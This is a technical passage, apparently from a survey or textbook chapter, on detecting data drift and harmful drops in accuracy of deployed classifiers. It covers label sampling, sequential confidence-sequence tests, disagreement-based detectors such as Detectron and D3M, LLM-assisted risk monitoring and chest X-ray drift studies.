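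They compared detectors on 19 data streams, retraining the model on the latest labeled inputs after every alarm. The next table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

| Data stream | Never retrained | Student-teacher | Test on each feature | Detector with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying insects, altered features | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
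| Movement sensors | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Poker hands | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Bike rentals | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Credit scoring | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

On the insect data, whose creators had introduced the drift into the features, the student-teacher method matched the detector that used labels. On the bike rental data, it raised no alarm, and the model stayed nearly useless. The feature test seems to do much better there, but it needed labels for 98% of the stream. Retraining after every 1,000 inputs needed as many labels and gave the same kappa, so the improvement doesn't show that the feature test detected drift at the right times.

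On the credit-scoring data, none of the label-free detectors improved on the model that was never retrained. Missing labels may not be the only reason, because a detector that was given half of the labels did no better. Across all 19 streams, the student-teacher method used the fewest labels of the four label-free detectors but had the worst average rank for predictive performance.

### Checking a few labels

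A small random sample of labels can reveal a drop in accuracy that would not show up in any number of unlabeled transactions. Suppose the payment company investigates 100 randomly chosen transactions and raises an alarm if the model got at least ten wrong. This test has a 2.8% chance of a false alarm if accuracy is still 95%, and a 91% chance of detecting a drop to 86%.

The company may do better by dividing the traffic into groups. Suppose it uses five groups of equal size, one of them the small online purchases, and labels ten transactions from each. If it raises an alarm when any group has three or more mistakes, the false-alarm rate is 5.6% and the power is at least 94%, with half as many labels. But if the new fraud is spread evenly over the groups, the power is only 57%.

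*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) combines stratified sampling, which divides cases into groups, with importance sampling, which gives more informative cases a higher chance of being labeled. Under mild conditions, the performance estimates are unbiased and have a smaller mean squared error than either technique alone with the same number of labels. A very poor choice of sampling probabilities can reduce the benefit.

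Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, developed a detector called CDSeer with the telecommunications company Ericsson. It works as follows:

1. Group the latest 1,000 inputs into clusters of similar cases.
2. Ask an expert to label one case from each cluster, at most 1% of the inputs. The expert may choose an easier case from the same cluster or skip some clusters.
3. Keep the 15 most recent labels and spread them to similar unlabeled cases.
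4. Train a second model, the inspector, on the result.
5. Raise an alarm if the deployed model and the inspector start to disagree more often, again using a Page-Hinkley test.

Unlike the student in the previous method, the inspector learns from new labels, so it can change when the relation between inputs and labels changes, even if the inputs stay the same.

Three of the test data sets contain concept shift but no change in the inputs. Two of them, Sine and SEA, are artificial. In Sine, a point's label depends on which side of a curve it lies, and the first change reverses the labels. In SEA, the label depends on whether a sum exceeds a threshold, and the threshold changes. The third data set comes from Ericsson's routers, where equipment upgrades changed how the measurements related to congestion. In the next table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the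 share of changes that were found. ECHO is an earlier detector that also requests labels.

| Data | CDSeer precision | CDSeer recall | CDSeer labels | ECHO precision | ECHO recall | ECHO labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routers | 71.4% | 100% | 0.6% | 14.3% | 100% | 48.1% |
| SEA | 61.5% | 80% | 0.6% | 50.0% | 50% | 100% |
| Sine | 48.1% | 80% | 0.6% | 100% | 50% | 0.03% |

For the routers, 0.6% is about 280 labels in a month, which CDSeer requested in 80 batches. A Page-Hinkley test that used every label had perfect precision on all three data sets but found only half of the changes in two of them.

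Each data set has only two changes and the figures average five runs, so a detector with 80% recall found eight changes out of ten. About half of the alarms on Sine were false. The 0.6% seems to leave out the labels needed to retrain the deployed model. Retraining after CDSeer's alarms raised accuracy from 73.7% to 76.0% on Sine and by 0.2 points on the router data, but lowered it by 0.4 points on SEA.

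CDSeer requests labels even when nothing looks unusual. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) instead proposes two layers of tests for settings where labels are expensive. If a company requests labels only after a label-free alarm, it will investigate the imitated purchases only by chance.

The data that a detector flags can also be a poor choice for labeling and retraining. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) compared retraining on labels for flagged network traffic with retraining on the same number of labels for randomly chosen traffic. Accuracy was close to the best achievable with the random labels but consistently fell short of it with the flagged ones.

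Labels also go out of date. In an experiment in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), the label probabilities reversed while the candidate predictions and the frequency of each pattern stayed the same. A method that relied on its accumulated labels requested no new ones, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. Giving less weight to old labels raised accuracy to 67.7%. The paper recommends reserving some labels to check periodically whether the old ones are still valid.

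### How many labels are enough

The number of labels needed depends on what the company wants to know. To measure an accuracy of about 86% to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, it needs labels for about 1,200 randomly chosen inputs, however many classes there are. To measure it to within one point, it needs about 4,600.

Estimating how reliable a model is for every class is harder. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that return a set of plausible classes instead of a single one. The model gives each class a score, with lower scores for better matches, and includes the class if its score is below that class's threshold. The aim is to choose thresholds so that, for every class, at least 90% of the inputs that belong to it get a set that includes it. A model could achieve this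 without labels by always returning all the classes, but its sets would be useless.

Han and colleagues prove that unlabeled inputs can't determine the right thresholds if the shift is unrestricted. Suppose a group of inputs gets high scores for the class "fraud". The threshold has to be high if these inputs are fraudulent, but can be low if they are legitimate. A rule that doesn't use labels returns the same sets in both cases, so to be safe it has to include "fraud" even when the inputs are legitimate.

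With K classes and a tolerated error of ε in each threshold, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to

K × log(K) / ε² in total, or log(K) / ε² per class.

Halving the tolerated error therefore takes four times as many labels. The factor log(K) arises because all K thresholds must be right at once. The proof that no method can work with fewer labels, apart from a constant factor, assumes that the analyst fixes the number of labels per class in advance.

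The paper also gives a concrete minimum for its own procedure. With a required coverage of 90% and 95% confidence in all the thresholds together, it can set a finite threshold for a class only if the number of labels m in that class satisfies

0.9ᵐ ≤ 0.05 / (2K).

For 60 classes, this takes 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. But in a test on recognizing 60 human actions, 79 labels per class gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary thresholds, which used the same labels but had no joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, the sets were still 2.25 times as large.

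A fraud model has only two classes, so 42 labels per class are enough for finite thresholds. But if one transaction in 200 is fraudulent, the company has to investigate 8,400 random transactions on average to find 42 frauds.

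## Alarms for a rise in the error rate

The payment company in the previous section tested one sample of 100 labeled transactions. A company that labels a few transactions every day will want to test after each one and raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If it repeats an ordinary test this way, false alarms accumulate, as they do in the bank's monthly tests. With normally distributed data, a two-sided test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, gives at least one false alarm in about 37% of runs of 100 observations and 53% of runs of 1,000, and a false alarm is certain if the testing never stops.

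Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test that permits continuous checking and ignores shifts that do little harm. The monitor raises an alarm when

lower bound on deployment error > upper bound on reference error + tolerance.

Suppose the company's model got 5% of 10,000 reference transactions wrong. With 97.5% confidence, its true error rate on such transactions is at most about 5.6%. If the company tolerates a rise of three percentage points, the alarm sounds when the lower bound on the deployment error passes 8.6%. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler but doesn't account for the low variance of such rare mistakes, so it would raise the upper bound on the reference error to 6.4% and delay the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore prefer bounds that adapt to the variance.

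### Confidence sequences

The reference data have a fixed size, so an ordinary upper bound is enough for them. The company recalculates the lower bound after every new label, so it needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds L₁, L₂, … that are all valid at once. An ordinary lower bound satisfies

P(error rate ≥ Lₜ) ≥ 1 − δ, for each t separately,

but a confidence sequence satisfies

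P(error rate ≥ Lₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 2.5%, there is at most a 2.5% chance that the lower bound will ever exceed the true error rate, however often the company checks. The upper bound on the reference error also has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong. If the error rate stays within the tolerance, a false alarm can happen only if at least one bound is wrong, so the chance of ever raising one is at most 5%.

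One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the error rate is above 8.6%. Each labeled transaction multiplies the gambler's money by 1.63 if the model was wrong and by 0.94 if it was right. At an error rate of exactly 8.6%, the average multiplier is 0.086 × 1.63 + 0.914 × 0.94 = 1, so the game is fair. At a lower error rate, the gambler loses on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning $1 into $40 in a fair or unfavorable game is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. The company can therefore check the balance after every transaction and raise an alarm if it reaches $40.

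To get the lower bound, the company runs a separate bet against every possible error rate. It permanently discards a rate when the bet against it reaches $40. The lowest rate that remains is Lₜ.

The multipliers in the example are the best choice if the true error rate is 14%, as it was after the fraudsters began to imitate small purchases. The alarm then comes after roughly 240 labels on average. The company wouldn't know this rate in advance, so practical methods adjust the bets to the errors seen so far or combine bets of many sizes.

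Continuous checking makes the bounds somewhat wider. An ordinary margin is proportional to √V / t, where V is the sum of the squared differences between each error and the average of the earlier ones. A common confidence sequence has a margin proportional to √(V × log log V) / t. The extra factor, √(log log V), grows by only about 20% as V rises from 100 to 10,000.

### What the labeled test requires

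The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas makes no assumption about the kind of shift, so it can also detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels. It requires independent cases and a bounded loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The labels can arrive late or in batches, but they have to come from representative cases. If the company received labels only for transactions that customers complained about, the bounds would describe the error rate among those transactions.

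When the error rate changes over time, the test tracks the running average,

(error rate at case 1 + … + error rate at case t) / t.

In a running average, a long period of good performance can hide a recent failure. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% over the first 2,000 transactions a company labels, then jumps to 14%. The running average doesn't reach 8% until the company has labeled another 1,000.

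As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of these tests does. This limits how often false alarms occur on average, as in a CUSUM chart, instead of limiting the chance of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proposes computing one confidence sequence forwards from the first case and others backwards from the latest case, and raising an alarm when the forward sequence and a backward one no longer overlap. For harmful shifts, the expected delay in detection is longer when the average loss rises less.

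### Replacing true errors with predicted ones

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt the test to unlabeled deployment data in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model, an error estimator, to predict from an input how large the deployed model's error will be. This may be easier than predicting the label, because the estimator only has to recognize the kinds of input on which the deployed model does badly.

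The simplest version puts the predicted errors into the test in place of the true ones. But a mediocre estimator gives a poor average, even if it usually ranks large errors above small ones. Amoukou and colleagues therefore count how many predicted errors exceed a threshold:

1. Train the estimator on half of a labeled data set that the deployed model hasn't seen.
2. On the other half, choose one threshold above which a true error counts as large and another above which a predicted error flags the case. Among the pairs of thresholds for which fewer than 20% of flags are wrong, take the pair that flags the highest share of large errors.
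3. In deployment, compute the share of cases flagged so far and subtract the share of all reference cases that were wrongly flagged.
4. Raise an alarm when a lower bound on the result exceeds an upper bound on the share of reference cases that were correctly flagged, plus a tolerance.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 reference cases have large errors. The estimator flags 75 cases, 60 of them correctly, so correct flags make up 6% of all reference cases and wrong flags 1.5%. If the estimator flags 15% of deployment cases, subtracting the 1.5% gives an estimated 13.5% that are correct flags. Leaving aside the margins for sampling error, the test compares this 13.5% with the 6%. A stricter version compares it with 10%, the share of all reference cases that have large errors. In the experiments, the stricter version raised fewer false alarms but missed many more harmful shifts.

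The limit on false alarms depends on wrong flags never making up a larger share of all cases in deployment, averaged over time, than they did in the reference data. In the example, that share is 1.5%. A bank might attract more applicants whom the estimator flags but the model classifies correctly. If correct flags stay at 6% of cases while wrong flags rise to 9%, the estimator again flags 15%, and the test raises an alarm although the model is no worse. Conversely, if the model makes more errors but the inputs look the same, the flags don't change and the test raises no alarm.

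Amoukou and colleagues found that this assumption held only about half the time in their experiments. When it failed, the excess of wrong flags was often below one percentage point. The margins for sampling error can absorb an excess this small. A tolerance of one point can too, but the main experiments used a tolerance of zero.

### Results without labels

The first large experiment used data on California house prices, bicycle rentals, home-equity credit and a health survey. Amoukou and colleagues removed part of the training data, such as 80% of the cases with an above-median value of some feature, so that the model would do badly on similar cases. They then gradually reintroduced such cases during deployment, which produced 7,273 shifts. The error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors.

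The second experiment used US census data. For each state, the researchers trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and to later years. Each shift began at case 3,300.

| Data | Method | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false | Average alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four data sets, simulated shifts | Share of flagged cases | 83% | 11% | – |
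| Four data sets, simulated shifts | Average predicted error | 67% | 41% | – |
| Census, natural shifts | Share of flagged cases | 48% | 1.9% | case 3,727 |
| Census, natural shifts | Average predicted error | 1% | 19% | case 4,945 |

Counting flags worked much better than averaging predicted errors. On the census data, the alarm came on average 427 cases after the shift, which is fast compared with waiting a year for loan outcomes. But the method missed more than half of the harmful shifts. This may be partly because any rise in the error rate, even a very small one, counted as harmful.

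The 83% detection rate measures how closely the label-free monitor reproduced a labeled one, because a simulated shift counted as harmful if the same test raised an alarm when given the true errors. The two methods also had different sets of harmful shifts to detect, since the labeled version of the first raised 2,971 alarms and the labeled version of the second raised 1,218.

### Searching for models that disagree

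Another way to look for harm is to check whether the training data still determine the right predictions for the new inputs. Suppose a bank trained its model on applicants aged 25 to 60, and many new applicants are over 70. If another model fits the training data equally well but makes different predictions for the older applicants, the training data give no reason to trust either model's predictions for them.

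Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron. They train new models of the same type as the deployed one to classify the training data correctly and to disagree with the deployed model on the new inputs. With N classes, the loss for a new input is

−(1/(N − 1)) × Σ log(probability of class c), summed over every class c that the deployed model did not predict.

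Suppose the deployed model predicts "cat" and the other classes are "dog" and "fox". A new model that gives these three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. If the probabilities change to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, the loss falls to 0.8. Training therefore moves probability away from the deployed model's answer and spreads it over the other classes.

The new models must not lose accuracy on the old data in order to disagree, so Ginsberg and colleagues give each of the m new inputs a weight of 1/(m + 1). With 20 new inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts for 20/21, less than classifying one more training case correctly.

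Detectron trains several such models in turn, each on the new inputs where the earlier ones still agree with the deployed model. It then repeats the procedure with unseen inputs from the old distribution. If the models disagree with the deployed model on 12 of 20 new inputs but on only 4 of 20 old ones, the excess suggests that the training data do not constrain the predictions on the new inputs. Because Detectron uses every new input both to train the models and to count disagreements, it can work with very small samples.

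The theorem behind the test can establish that the inputs have shifted, but not that the shift is harmful. Without a shift, the numbers of disagreements on two equally large sets of unseen inputs have the same distribution. With ten inputs in each set, the probability that the new set has more disagreements than the old one is then at most 41%. A higher probability proves that the inputs have changed, but the deployed model may still make correct predictions for all of them.

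Amoukou and colleagues illustrate this with a perfect classifier whose inputs move to a region that it also classifies correctly. A flexible model can match it on the old data and disagree on the new, so the test raises an alarm over a harmless shift. They also compared Detectron with their own method on the health survey, using batches of different sizes:

| New cases | Detectron: harmful shifts detected | Detectron: false share of alarms | Flagged cases: harmful shifts detected | Flagged cases: false share of alarms |
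|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96% | 61% | 40% | 2% |
| 3,500 | 98% | 60% | 67% | 2% |
| 8,593 | 98% | 60% | 74% | 4% |

The comparison probably exaggerates Detectron's weakness. Detectron raised a false alarm on the first 100 cases in 1,126 of 1,700 runs (66%), although the first 1,300 cases contained no shift. Ginsberg and colleagues designed the test to compare new inputs with old ones, so a rate this high suggests that something in the set-up made the two samples differ.

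### Sampling the disagreements

Detectron has to train new models for every batch, and it needs the original training data to do so. Hospitals may not be allowed to keep patient records on the device that runs the model, and a small device may be too slow for the training. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, therefore replace the search with random sampling. Their method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), has three stages:

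1. **Train.** Fit a neural network whose last layer is Bayesian. For each input, this layer gives a normal distribution for the score of every class instead of a single score. The deployed model's prediction is the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** Draw m inputs at random from held-out reference data. Sample K sets of scores from the last layer, convert each set into predictions, and record how often they differ from the deployed model's. Keep the highest of the K disagreement rates. Repeat this many times to find out how high the maximum usually gets without a shift.
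3. **Deploy.** Compute the same maximum for m new inputs. Raise an alarm if it reaches the top α of the values from calibration.

Suppose that with batches of 50 inputs, the maximum disagreement rate is below 18% in 90% of the calibration rounds. If one set of sampled predictions differs from the deployed model's predictions on 13 of 50 new inputs, the maximum is at least 26%, and a monitor with α = 10% raises an alarm.

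Because only the last layer is random, the sampled predictions tend to be alike. Nguyen and colleagues make them more varied by raising the softmax temperature and sampling each predicted class according to its probability. If the temperature is too high, however, the monitor can raise an alarm on every batch, even when there is no shift.

### The limits of D3M's guarantee

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealized version of their method that searches through all models with a low error rate on the old data. The proofs cover two-class tasks and assume that one fixed rule determines the correct class of every input before and after the shift, which excludes concept shift. The practical version only samples models, varying just the last layer, and some of these models may have too high an error rate on the old data to meet the idealized version's requirement.

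Under these assumptions, a rise in the deployed model's error rate implies a rise in disagreement. The true rule fits the old data perfectly and disagrees with the deployed model exactly where that model is wrong, so a search that includes the true rule can find this disagreement.

A rise in disagreement doesn't guarantee a rise in the error rate. The D3M paper states that it does if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a bound on the models' error rate on the old data and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance, the largest possible change in the probability of any set of inputs. But the inputs on which two models disagree are such a set, so their probability can't rise by more than κ, and no real shift can meet the condition. D3M's guarantee is therefore about disagreement, and a shift counts as harmless only if no well-fitting model disagrees with the deployed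 model more on the new inputs than on the old.

For shifts that are harmless in this sense, the idealized version raises a false alarm with a probability of at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training cases. To detect a harmful shift reliably, it needs a number of new inputs that grows in proportion to

1 / (ξ − 2ε)²,

where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement for any well-fitting model. With ε = 5%, detecting a rise of 20 points takes four times as many inputs as detecting a rise of 30 points, because ξ − 2ε falls from 20 to 10 points.

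D3M can miss a harmful shift even with more data. Suppose one well-fitting model disagrees with the deployed one on 2% of old inputs and 6% of new ones, while another disagrees on 8% of old inputs and 1% of new ones. The first model's rising disagreement signals a harmful shift, but D3M compares only the maximum rates, which are 8% on old inputs and 6% on new ones, so it is unlikely to raise an alarm. Such misses are less likely when the deployed model is more accurate, because well-fitting models then have less room to disagree with it on the old data.

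### Harmful and harmless shifts in hospitals

Nguyen and colleagues first tested D3M on shifts known to reduce accuracy. These were heart-disease records from different hospitals, the newer photographs of CIFAR-10.1 and tissue images from new hospitals (Camelyon17). With α = 10%, the detection rates for batches of 10 and 50 inputs were:

| Method | Heart disease, 10 | Heart disease, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 |
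|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Ensemble of networks | 13% | 64% | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Softmax outputs | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Domain classifier | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |

The two disagreement tests did much better than the others on most small batches. Detectron had the higher detection rate in six of nine comparisons, including those with batches of 20, so D3M's main advantage is that it needs no training data or retraining after deployment. D3M's results were also less stable. On the heart-disease data, its average detection rate fell from 38% with 10 inputs to 25% with 20, and the standard deviation across ten runs was between 19 and 33 points.

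Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on data from internal medicine wards, under a harmless and a harmful shift. They first trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, and applied it to data from each later half-year. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods at α = 5%. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures with a growing share of other age groups. Performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the best alternatives.

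The results over time are more informative, because a test for any change in the inputs can also detect a new age group. But the results over time come from one prediction task, and a low alarm rate there doesn't rule out false alarms on other harmless shifts.

### A language model checked by another model

A company that answers customers' questions with a language model can afford to pay people to check only some of the answers. A second language model can check far more of them cheaply, but it will also make mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of check in the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas.

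The monitoring model answers the same questions as the deployed model. A difference between their answers counts as a machine-detected error. The method then uses prediction-powered inference, a general technique that corrects an average of machine-made labels with a few human ones. At each step, the estimated error rate is

η × (machine-detected error rate on the unlabeled cases)
+ human-detected error rate on the labeled cases
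− η × (machine-detected error rate on the labeled cases),

where the weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the machine.

Suppose η = 1 and the machine marks 20% of 1,500 unlabeled answers as wrong. Among 100 answers that people have checked, the machine marks 18 as wrong, but people find 13 wrong. The machine's rate is five points too high on these answers, so the estimate for all answers is 20% + 13% − 18% = 15%.

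The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the machine is, provided the human-labeled answers come from the same distribution as the others. The two machine-detected rates then have the same expected value, so on average they cancel and leave the human-detected error rate. The company must also choose the weight η from earlier data, because a weight chosen from the current answers could be correlated with the errors in them.

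An unbiased estimate is useful only if it varies less than the human labels do. Let p be the true error rate, q the machine-detected rate and γ the covariance between true and machine-detected errors. With n labeled and N unlabeled answers per step, the variances are

human labels alone: p(1 − p)/n,

combined estimate: η² q(1 − q)/N + [p(1 − p) + η² q(1 − q) − 2ηγ]/n.

The last term, −2ηγ, is the benefit from a machine that detects errors where people do. The best weight for reducing the variance is

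η = γ / [(1 + n/N) × q(1 − q)].

### When the machine's labels help

A lower variance doesn't guarantee an earlier alarm. With one human label per step, the human estimate is always between 0 and 1, but the combined estimate can lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η, so its confidence sequence has to allow for more extreme values. Zhang and colleagues derive approximate formulas for the time to an alarm that account for this wider range.

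Suppose the deployed model is wrong 20% of the time, the limit is 15%, and each step brings one human-labeled and 15 unlabeled answers. The machine also detects errors in 20% of answers. A good machine catches 90% of the real errors, while a poor one catches half of them. With a 5% chance that the lower bound fails, and with the bound tuned to each case, the formulas give:

| Estimate | Weight η | Variance per step | Steps to alarm |
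|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | – | 0.160 | 460 |
| With a good machine | 1 | 0.051 | 340 |
| With a good machine | 0.82 (lowest variance) | 0.045 | 300 |
| With a poor machine | 1 | 0.211 | 730 |
| With a poor machine | 0.35 (lowest variance) | 0.139 | 460 |

The good machine saves up to 160 human labels. The poor machine delays the alarm by 270 steps if the company trusts it fully, but does not delay it at the lower weight. The saving also depends on how far the error rate is above the limit. If the limit were 10% instead of 15%, the alarm would take about 130 steps with human labels alone and just as many with the good machine at η = 1, because the range penalty would cancel the benefit of the lower variance.

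In practice, nobody knows the covariance in advance, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the best weight from the 60 preceding steps and update it as monitoring continues.

### Harder questions from step 200

The deployed model in their question-answering experiment was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from Alibaba. It answered questions from five public benchmarks on general knowledge, medicine, common sense and social situations. Each step provided 15 questions without known answers and one with a known answer, which stood in for a human label. From step 200, Zhang and colleagues introduced harder questions that a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had got wrong.

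The running average of the error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the supervised baseline, which used only the true labels, did so at about step 530, both more than 200 steps after the average passed the limit. The experiments generally allowed a fairly high false-alarm probability of 25%, and a lower one would have delayed the alarms further.

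A better monitoring model shortened the delay. These are the average steps at which the alarm came:

| Monitoring model | Fixed weight, η = 1 | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1 and an adaptive weight, the alarm came about 80 steps earlier than with the true labels alone. This saves about 80 human labels, but GPT-4.1 has to answer about 7,200 questions. With the weakest monitor and a fixed weight, there was almost no gain. The way the researchers chose the harder questions may have put the Qwen monitors at a disadvantage, because related models may fail on the same questions. If the monitor repeats the deployed model's wrong answer, it misses the error, and only the human labels reveal it.

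Zhang and colleagues give no alarm time on these questions for the unsupervised baseline, which uses no labels in deployment. They do report results for all three methods on an image classifier with gradually increasing noise, where the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the supervised method at about step 800, but the unsupervised method raised none during the experiment. The unsupervised method replaces true errors with a signal computed from the inputs and the model, and its guarantee needs an assumption about false flags similar to the one Amoukou and colleagues make.

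Zhang and colleagues used the deployed model's own predicted class as the label for unlabeled images. They measured the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the label, because counting mistakes against the model's own predictions would never find any. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 when they used true labels alone.

When human labels are available at only some steps, Zhang and colleagues use the combined estimate at those steps and the unsupervised bound at the others. This still detected an image shift sooner than the supervised test did. But the limit on false alarms then depends on the assumption about false flags, which is not needed when labels arrive at every step.

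## Chest X-ray models before and after COVID-19

In March 2020, hospitals in Ontario began to X-ray growing numbers of patients with COVID-19, a disease missing from the training data of every existing chest X-ray model. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used this event to test label-free monitors. The researchers collected 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system with three sites in Mississauga. They simulated deployment by running a classifier on the stored images afterwards, and no doctor used its output.

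The classifier is a neural network pretrained on a public collection of X-rays. Kore and colleagues trained it further on 10,000 of the hospital's images from early 2016. It gives each image a probability for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia or lung opacity, but COVID-19 is not one of them. The researchers measured its performance against labels for these findings, which a program extracted from the radiologists' written reports. The monitors don't use these labels.

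### Three signals and two moving windows

The image signal comes from an autoencoder, which compresses each X-ray to 512 numbers. The output signal is the classifier's 14 probabilities, similar to the softmax outputs used in the tests described earlier. The combined signal joins the two into 526 numbers. For each signal, a kernel test compares an earlier sample of images with a later one and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 5%.

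For their pandemic experiment, Kore and colleagues drew 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with 30 days between them. They then moved both periods forward together. They lengthened any period that had fewer than 500 images, which happened early in the pandemic because patients stayed away from hospitals.

The combined signal detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues don't give the delay in days. They also don't report the image and output signals separately for the pandemic, so it is unclear which reacted first.

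Some delay is unavoidable with such windows. Ten days after the first COVID-19 patient, at most a third of the days in a 30-day window can include COVID-19 patients, and the fraction is even smaller in a longer window.

Moving both windows also makes alarms temporary. Once the earlier period includes COVID-19 patients, the two samples look alike again and the alarm stops, even though the patients still differ from those of 2016. To know whether its patients still resemble those it tested the model on, a hospital also needs to compare them with a fixed reference sample.

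The alarm doesn't prove that the test detected the disease itself, because the mix of patients also changed during the first wave, when fewer people came to hospital with other illnesses. The evidence also comes from a single event, and the p-values aren't corrected for repeated testing.

### Patient mix and sample size

Kore and colleagues simulated shifts to compare the signals under known changes. They replaced between 5% and 50% of a random sample of 4,000 images with images of patients from one group, such as young adults, and compared the result with an unaltered sample of the same size. The combined signal was usually more sensitive than the image signal alone, and the output signal did almost as well as the combination.

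Sensitivity varied widely between groups. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

| Added group | Share of all patients | Addition needed for an alarm | Group's share after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 35 | 6% | 5% | 11% |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 70% |
| Aged 65 and over | 62% | 30% | 73% |

Kore and colleagues first suspected that rare groups are easier to detect. But the test detected added inpatients more easily than added outpatients, who make up only 19% of patients, so they left the cause open. The mathematics of the kernel test offers a partial explanation. If a fraction x of the sample comes from added members of a group whose usual share is s, then with unlimited data

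MMD = x × (1 − s) × d,

where d is the MMD between the group's images and everyone else's. The factor 1 − s is 0.94 for young adults and 0.38 for people over 65, so rarity does help. But d matters as well, and a common group can be easier to detect than a rare one if its images are distinctive enough.

Kore and colleagues say a monitor could be unfair, because it may detect a change among some patients much later than a similar change among others.

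Small samples made detection much harder. With 4,000 images, the test detected an increase in men only when the addition reached 40%. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when the added men made up half of the sample. The pandemic triggered an alarm with only 500 images, which suggests that it changed the X-rays far more than these additions did. The hospital system averages about 4,000 images a month, so it could fill the larger sample monthly, but a small hospital might need a year.

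### Why measured performance stayed steady

The classifier's AUROC, which measures how well its scores rank positive cases above negative ones, barely changed during the first wave when averaged over the findings. This doesn't show that the classifier worked well on COVID-19 cases, because none of the labels record the disease. A typical COVID-19 X-ray shows cloudy areas, or opacities, in both lungs. If the classifier predicts "lung opacity" and the radiologist's report mentions an opacity, the prediction counts as correct, even though the classifier can't indicate a new disease.

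Averaging can also hide a failure. If all 14 findings have an AUROC of 0.80 and one drops to 0.66, the average falls only to 0.79.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common a finding is. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of images with pneumonia and 20% of those without. If the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 5% to 20%, the share of flags that are correct rises from 17% to 50%. The AUROC stays the same as long as the distribution of images within each class doesn't change.

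The simulated shifts showed the same pattern. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged scores moved by less than 3%, while F1 scores for individual findings moved more. The individual scores are also noisier, so checking all of them would produce more false alarms.

The labels may also drift. If radiologists describe images differently during a pandemic, the program that extracts labels from their reports may make different mistakes. The study therefore shows that inputs can change while measured performance stays steady, but not whether the shift harmed patients.

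### Detectable, task-relevant and harmful shifts

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), Badea, Rotaru and colleagues designed a simulation to separate three things an alarm can mean. A shift is detectable if a test finds a difference in the data it monitors. It is task-relevant if it affects information that the classifier uses, and harmful if it worsens a chosen measure of performance.

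The study used ChestMNIST, a public set of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, and two existing classifiers trained on other collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. It covered five findings, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. It altered the images in ten ways, such as blurring, rotating or brightening, at three strengths each. Each alarm test compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones.

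The main comparison is between tests at two points in the classifier. One monitors the features, the 1,024 numbers that enter the final layer, after reducing them to 64. The other monitors the five scores, or logits, that the final layer computes from the features. Badea and colleagues also tried raw pixels, the predicted probabilities and an error estimator like that of Amoukou and colleagues.

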